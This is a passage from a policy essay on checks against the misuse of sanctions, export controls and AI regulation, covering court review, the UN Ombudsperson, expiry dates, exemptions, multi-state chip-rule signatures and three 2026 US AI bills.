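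The victory had limits. It took almost twelve years and came after the UN had removed Kadi from its list in 2012. He was rich enough to pay lawyers throughout. In the United States, a federal judge applied a more deferential test and upheld the Treasury's separate listing of him in 2012, and he stayed on that list until 2014.

Another weakness of court review is that one sound reason is enough to uphold a listing. If an official gives five independent reasons and each has a 30 per cent chance of surviving in court, the chance that at least one survives is 83 per cent. Officials who fear review can therefore protect a listing by adding reasons, without being more careful about whom they list.

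Few courts have come as close to Justice Jackson's reasoning as Britain's Supreme Court, which examined the government's choice of target. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because its services might help Iran's nuclear programme. In June 2013 a majority of the judges struck the measure down, reasoning that any Iranian bank might have presented the same risk and that ministers had not justified singling out this one.

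### Why Xiaomi won and DJI lost

Four Chinese companies have challenged US restrictions in American courts. Two of them were the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung, which the Pentagon named as "Communist Chinese military companies" in January 2021. An executive order barred Americans from buying shares in companies with that label. Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the measure against Xiaomi in March, days before the ban on its shares was due to take effect, and the one against Luokung in May.

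The Pentagon's case against Xiaomi rested mainly on the company's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on an award that a Chinese ministry had given its founder. Contreras pointed out that about 500 entrepreneurs had received the award. He also noted that the Pentagon had not used its power to make such designations for about two decades, which weakened its claim that national security urgently required the designation. The Pentagon soon agreed to drop Xiaomi.

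Congress had meanwhile written a broader law covering companies that contribute to China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Pentagon used this law to list DJI, the drone maker, in 2022 and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024. The companies sued, and Judge Paul Friedman ruled against both in 2025, Hesai in July and DJI in September. He rejected several of the Pentagon's grounds for listing DJI but found that the company's state-recognised technology centre and the military uses of its drones were enough to justify the listing. Both companies appealed.

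The law probably explains more of the difference than the judges do. Almost any successful technology company in China has had some official recognition and makes something an army could use, so the Pentagon can usually meet the new test easily. The Pentagon also documented its decisions better. While Hesai's case was pending, it withdrew the company's listing and issued a new one with fuller reasons. Defenders of selective controls can say that the threat of review made officials justify their decisions more carefully. Critics can answer that the fuller justification came after the decision and did not change the target.

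Judges tend to defer when a legislature has written a loose test, officials have assembled a respectable file, and the court asks only whether a reasonable official could have reached the decision. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases in 2026 also differed on whether to limit themselves to that question. Judicial review does much less to prevent drift that a broad statute already permits. It can still influence officials who want to avoid losing in court. That seems to be why the government loosened encryption controls before the courts had finished with Bernstein's case.

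How quickly a court rules also matters. Xiaomi won its injunction 57 days after it was listed, early enough to prevent most of the damage, but a company that wins after six years may have no customers left.

### Notice and written reasons

Courts can review a decision properly only if someone has recorded the reasons for it. The person affected also needs to know those reasons, because often only that person can point out that the file describes someone else.

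The usual objection is that a warning lets the target escape. The European court accepted this objection for the first freeze of a person's assets, since money can leave a bank in minutes, but required officials to give reasons then or soon afterwards. The objection is weaker for other controls. A company about to lose access to an AI model has nothing comparable to hide, although a spy might use the model more intensively in the last few days.

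American law gives some protection to people with property in the United States. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a naval training area in Oregon. Two years later the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Ralls then settled with the government and still sold the projects.

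Foreigners without property in the United States usually get less legal protection. When the evidence is secret, Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read the file on the target's behalf. After reading it, they generally cannot discuss it with the target, who may be the only person able to explain an odd payment or a misleading photograph.

Published criteria can also be too vague to restrain officials. The Entity List's criteria have been public since 2008, but they include activity contrary to American foreign policy, which can mean nearly anything. A criterion restrains officials when an outsider with the same file would usually reach the same decision. "More than half owned by a listed company" meets that standard. "Trusted" does not, though it is the word Lutnick used for the organisations allowed to have Mythos 5.

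### A reviewer from outside

Courts normally review whether a decision was lawful when officials made it. For a person who once deserved to be on a list but has since changed, it is more useful to review whether the listing is justified now. Since 2010, an official has reviewed listings on the UN's al-Qaeda list this way, largely because the Kadi litigation had made European governments doubt that they could lawfully keep enforcing the list.

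The office is called the Ombudsperson, and Kimberly Prost, now one of the sanctioned judges in The Hague, was the first to hold it. A listed person can petition the Ombudsperson directly. The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments and two months talking with the petitioner, and may extend each stage by two months. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee on whether the listing still has a reasonable and credible basis.

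Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members vote to keep the name or one of them sends the case to the full Security Council. Previously, removal needed every member's consent, so a single government could keep a name on the list. If each member independently accepted a deserved removal 95 per cent of the time, all fifteen would accept it only 46 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, the chance that all fifteen would wrongly vote to keep the name is negligible. The committee never overturned a recommendation to remove someone during Prost's five years.

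By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed roughly 90 cases. About two-thirds ended in removal, which took some 60 people and more than two dozen organisations off the list. Just before the office opened, the committee had reviewed the same list, which then also included the Taliban. It examined 488 names and removed 45, or 9 per cent, including some people who had died.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because people with good cases are more likely to petition. Even so, the committee had recently reviewed many of these names and decided to keep them, and an independent reviewer with much the same information then found insufficient reason to do so. This comes closer than anything else in the record to the test that critics and defenders of selective controls should want, because the control stayed the same and only the review changed. The result supports the critics'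 claim that officials left alone keep names too long, but it provides little evidence about whether officials added the names for improper reasons.

The UN's other lists have no Ombudsperson. People on them can apply to a "focal point", an office that originally did little more than forward requests to the governments concerned. In 2024 the Security Council let it gather more information and speak with applicants. The Taliban lost access to the Ombudsperson in 2011, when the Council split their list from al-Qaeda's. That July the committee in charge removed 14 of them from the list, and diplomats presented this as encouragement for peace talks. So removal there followed diplomacy, as it did with Indian companies on the Entity List.

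The Ombudsperson depends on governments to share intelligence, which they may decline to do, and works on a short contract without the protections of a judge. The post stood empty for almost a year from August 2017, and governments that dislike the office can weaken it by delaying an appointment. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, who filled the post in 2018, left in 2021 complaining about its lack of institutional independence.

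### Expiry dates

If officials seldom undo a control, a legislature can set it to expire unless someone acts to extend it. The value of the deadline depends mostly on who has to do so.

Most US sanctions depend on a declared national emergency, which under a 1976 law lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The president renews an emergency by signing a short notice. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. By 2025 more than 40 emergencies were in force. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling the president has been able to veto it. President Trump vetoed two such resolutions in 2019.

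The US government once kept its export controls in force after the law authorizing them had expired. The Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001 because Congress had not agreed on a replacement. President Bush declared the lapse a national emergency and continued the regulations under an emergency powers statute that Congress had written for another purpose. He and his successors renewed the emergency until Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

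Deadlines have worked better where the legislature itself has to vote. Part of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI demand business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans. Congress renewed the power several times with little change. When it came up again in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress let it lapse briefly and then ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the two chambers could not agree on another renewal, and the power expired. The deadlines ensured that Congress debated the power, but it made significant changes only after learning what the agency was doing.

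Expiry dates can also apply to individual names. In the earlier example, officials added 300 names a year and removed 2 per cent of the list annually, so a name stayed for 50 years on average and the list settled at 15,000. If each name instead lapsed after five years unless officials wrote out fresh reasons, and they did so for 80 per cent of names, a name would stay for 25 years on average and the list would settle at 7,500. If they renewed only half, the average stay would be ten years and the list would settle at 3,000. If they copied out the old reasons for nearly every name, the rule would add paperwork without shortening the list.

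The European Union's asset freezes over Ukraine lapse every six months unless all the member states agree to renew them. This rule is a safeguard against names staying on the list too long, but it also lets a government bargain for exemptions. In March 2025 Hungary threatened to withhold its agreement, and the other governments took several people off the list to get it, which is drift by exemption. Frequent renewal can also keep people under sanctions after they win in court. In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled the original listings of two Russian businessmen, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven, but both remained under sanctions because the ruling did not cover the EU's later decisions to renew the list.

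### Exemptions that nobody has to request

A standing exemption permits an activity in advance, so no official has to approve it. The UN Security Council adopted one for humanitarian work in December 2022, by fourteen votes with India abstaining. Supplying the money, goods or services that aid needs no longer breaches a UN asset freeze, even if some of it passes through a listed person's hands. India worried that armed groups would set themselves up as charities, so the Council at first limited the exemption to two years for the al-Qaeda list. It removed that limit in December 2024. Soon after the 2022 vote, the US Treasury issued general licences to similar effect, which anyone who meets the published terms can use without applying.

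Such an exemption mainly addresses the premise about over-cautious firms. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which earns $100 a year from each customer and faces a $100,000 fine, sees a 1 in 500 chance that a charity will get it fined. Its expected loss is $200, so it will close the account. If the exemption cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000, the expected loss falls to $20 and the bank will keep the account. But if staff must spend $150 a year checking that the charity's payments qualify, the bank will still refuse, because the exemption lowers its legal risk without increasing what it earns from the customer.

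A general licence also reduces lobbying, since nobody needs connections in the ministry to get permission that everybody already has. Lobbying shifts to the wording, which determines who is covered. The UN's exemption, for example, covers its own agencies, the Red Cross and charities that take part in UN-coordinated relief plans, along with their partners. A village association that does the same work alone may not be covered. A general licence is also easier to withdraw than a law, since officials can cancel it as easily as they issued it.

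These exemptions depend mostly on what someone is doing, while the ones Buterin fears, such as an exemption for the army, depend on who is doing it. The distinction blurs where an exemption defines an activity by listing the organisations trusted to carry it out.

### Several signatures

An authority that needs the agreement of others will find it harder to punish an opponent or reward a friend, but the others can also block sensible decisions. Suppose three governments decide independently whether to cut off a user. Each goes along with an abusive cutoff 10 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a justified one 10 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, an abusive cutoff goes through 0.1 per cent of the time, and a justified one is blocked about 27 per cent of the time.

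| Governments that must agree | Abuses that go ahead | Justified uses that fail |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring three signatures instead of two prevents 2.7 more abuses per hundred attempts but blocks 24.3 more justified uses per hundred. If attempted abuses and justified uses are equally common, the third signature is worth requiring only when an abuse does at least nine times as much harm as blocking a justified use.

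The figures also depend heavily on the three governments deciding independently. If a shared alarm, such as a war scare, led all three to approve an abuse 5 per cent of the time, and each still approved abuses 10 per cent of the time overall, all three would agree to about 5 per cent of abuses, fifty times as many as before. Friendly governments often share alarms and dislikes, so rivals make better co-signers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want access to large-scale AI computing to follow rules "agreed by democratic nations". Such a group would agree more easily, so its members' approval would be a weaker check on how it treated other countries.

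Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can change its control lists only by consensus, which prevents any one bloc from rewriting them. The members include rivals such as Russia and the United States, and they struggled to agree on updates after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies then wrote matching national controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement, and the United States published its controls in September 2024. The consensus rule has never restrained decisions about particular buyers, because each member issues its own licences.

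*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* sets out a more elaborate scheme for AI chips. A small group of major states or blocs would have to sign every change to the rules that chips enforce. Chips would receive the rules in firmware updates that expire, so owners could not keep using an old version. If the signers could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one, so no single state could shut down the world's chips by refusing to sign.

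If one signature were enough to extend old rules, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly extend the looser one for its own data centres. If extension requires a majority and there are only three signers, two of them can demand concessions from the third in return for their votes. Requiring unanimity for new rules lets the signer least worried about AI set the pace, and adding signers makes this worse because a larger group is more likely to include one that sees no danger. One alternative is a ratchet, under which rules may only become looser. This would prevent abusive tightening, but it would also stop officials from tightening the rules if they discovered a danger later.

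A rule that many states have signed can still discriminate. If a majority could pass rules, it could throttle a type of chip that one country mainly uses, without naming the country. The study identifies no clear way to rule this out and predicts that major states will insist on a veto instead. It also proposes a baseline amount of computing that every chip would always allow and no later rule could remove. It compares this baseline to a bill of rights, though the baseline would probably be very hard to build in early versions.

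The same study suggests a different arrangement for licences that keep individual chips running. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so somebody's chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused. On the figures above, only 0.1 per cent of attempted abuses would succeed. But the arrangement also makes exemptions easier to get. If each of three states would wrongly license a dangerous user 10 per cent of the time, that user would get a licence 27 per cent of the time, and a state's own military would presumably always get one. The design therefore protects well against drift by targeting but hardly at all against drift by exemption, which is the kind that worries Buterin.

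### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

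Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a bill from July. The original, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, set requirements that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy is the only Republican behind the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts.

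Accounts of the bills have focused much more on the new powers than on appeals, notice and expiry dates, but the bills may still include these. Some safeguards are already clear from the bills' main features.

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding published standard | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government sets safety standards that models must meet |
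| Fact-finding outside the government | Yes, by independent verification organisations | Yes, by independent verification organisations | No, government evaluators work inside the companies |
| Who must act to keep a model off the market | The government | Nobody, since release waits for approval | The Commerce Secretary, if the model meets the standards |
| Check by a second authority | States may add rules but cannot lift a federal block | States may add rules but cannot lift a federal block | States may add rules but cannot lift a federal block |

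FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three, but it is not necessarily the least prone to drift. A power to block dangerous models without a binding standard for danger gives officials considerable discretion. The risk of drift would depend largely on how far officials had to follow the verifiers' findings, and on who chose and paid the verifiers.

Under MONITOR, delay works against the developer. An official who disliked a company could hold up its application simply by not acting on it, and so avoid giving reasons a court could examine. Automatic approval after a deadline would prevent this, but it could let a dangerous model through when the office is short of staff. Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. That would at least replace private requests, like those that held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with decisions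 that someone has to sign.

SAFE has the clearest standards and the strongest powers. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities may grow. If each company has its own limit, officials could press one harder than its competitor. A common limit would avoid this, though it might affect leading and lagging companies very differently. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which is closer to Buterin's first choice. Judges would normally decide such cases after the harm occurred, under the same rule for every developer.

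*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines a bill whose sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process". Jacobs describes its emergency authority as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act would take 18 months to start. If the safety standards are among the delayed parts, the Secretary would hold the bill's most discretionary power during those 18 months without the rules that should guide it.

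Federal courts offer a precedent for short emergency orders. A judge who grants a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side can generally make it last up to 14 days, and can extend it once for the same period. If that limit had applied to Lutnick's order of 12 June, the order would have lapsed on 26 June, the day he began naming the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5, unless he had persuaded a judge to extend it.

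Courts can review the actions of most federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from most of that law. The Commerce Department therefore runs these controls with unusually little court supervision. Congress could prevent the new regulator from having the same freedom by stating in the bill that the Administrative Procedure Act applies. It would also have to stop officials from using export powers to block a model that the new act would not let them block.
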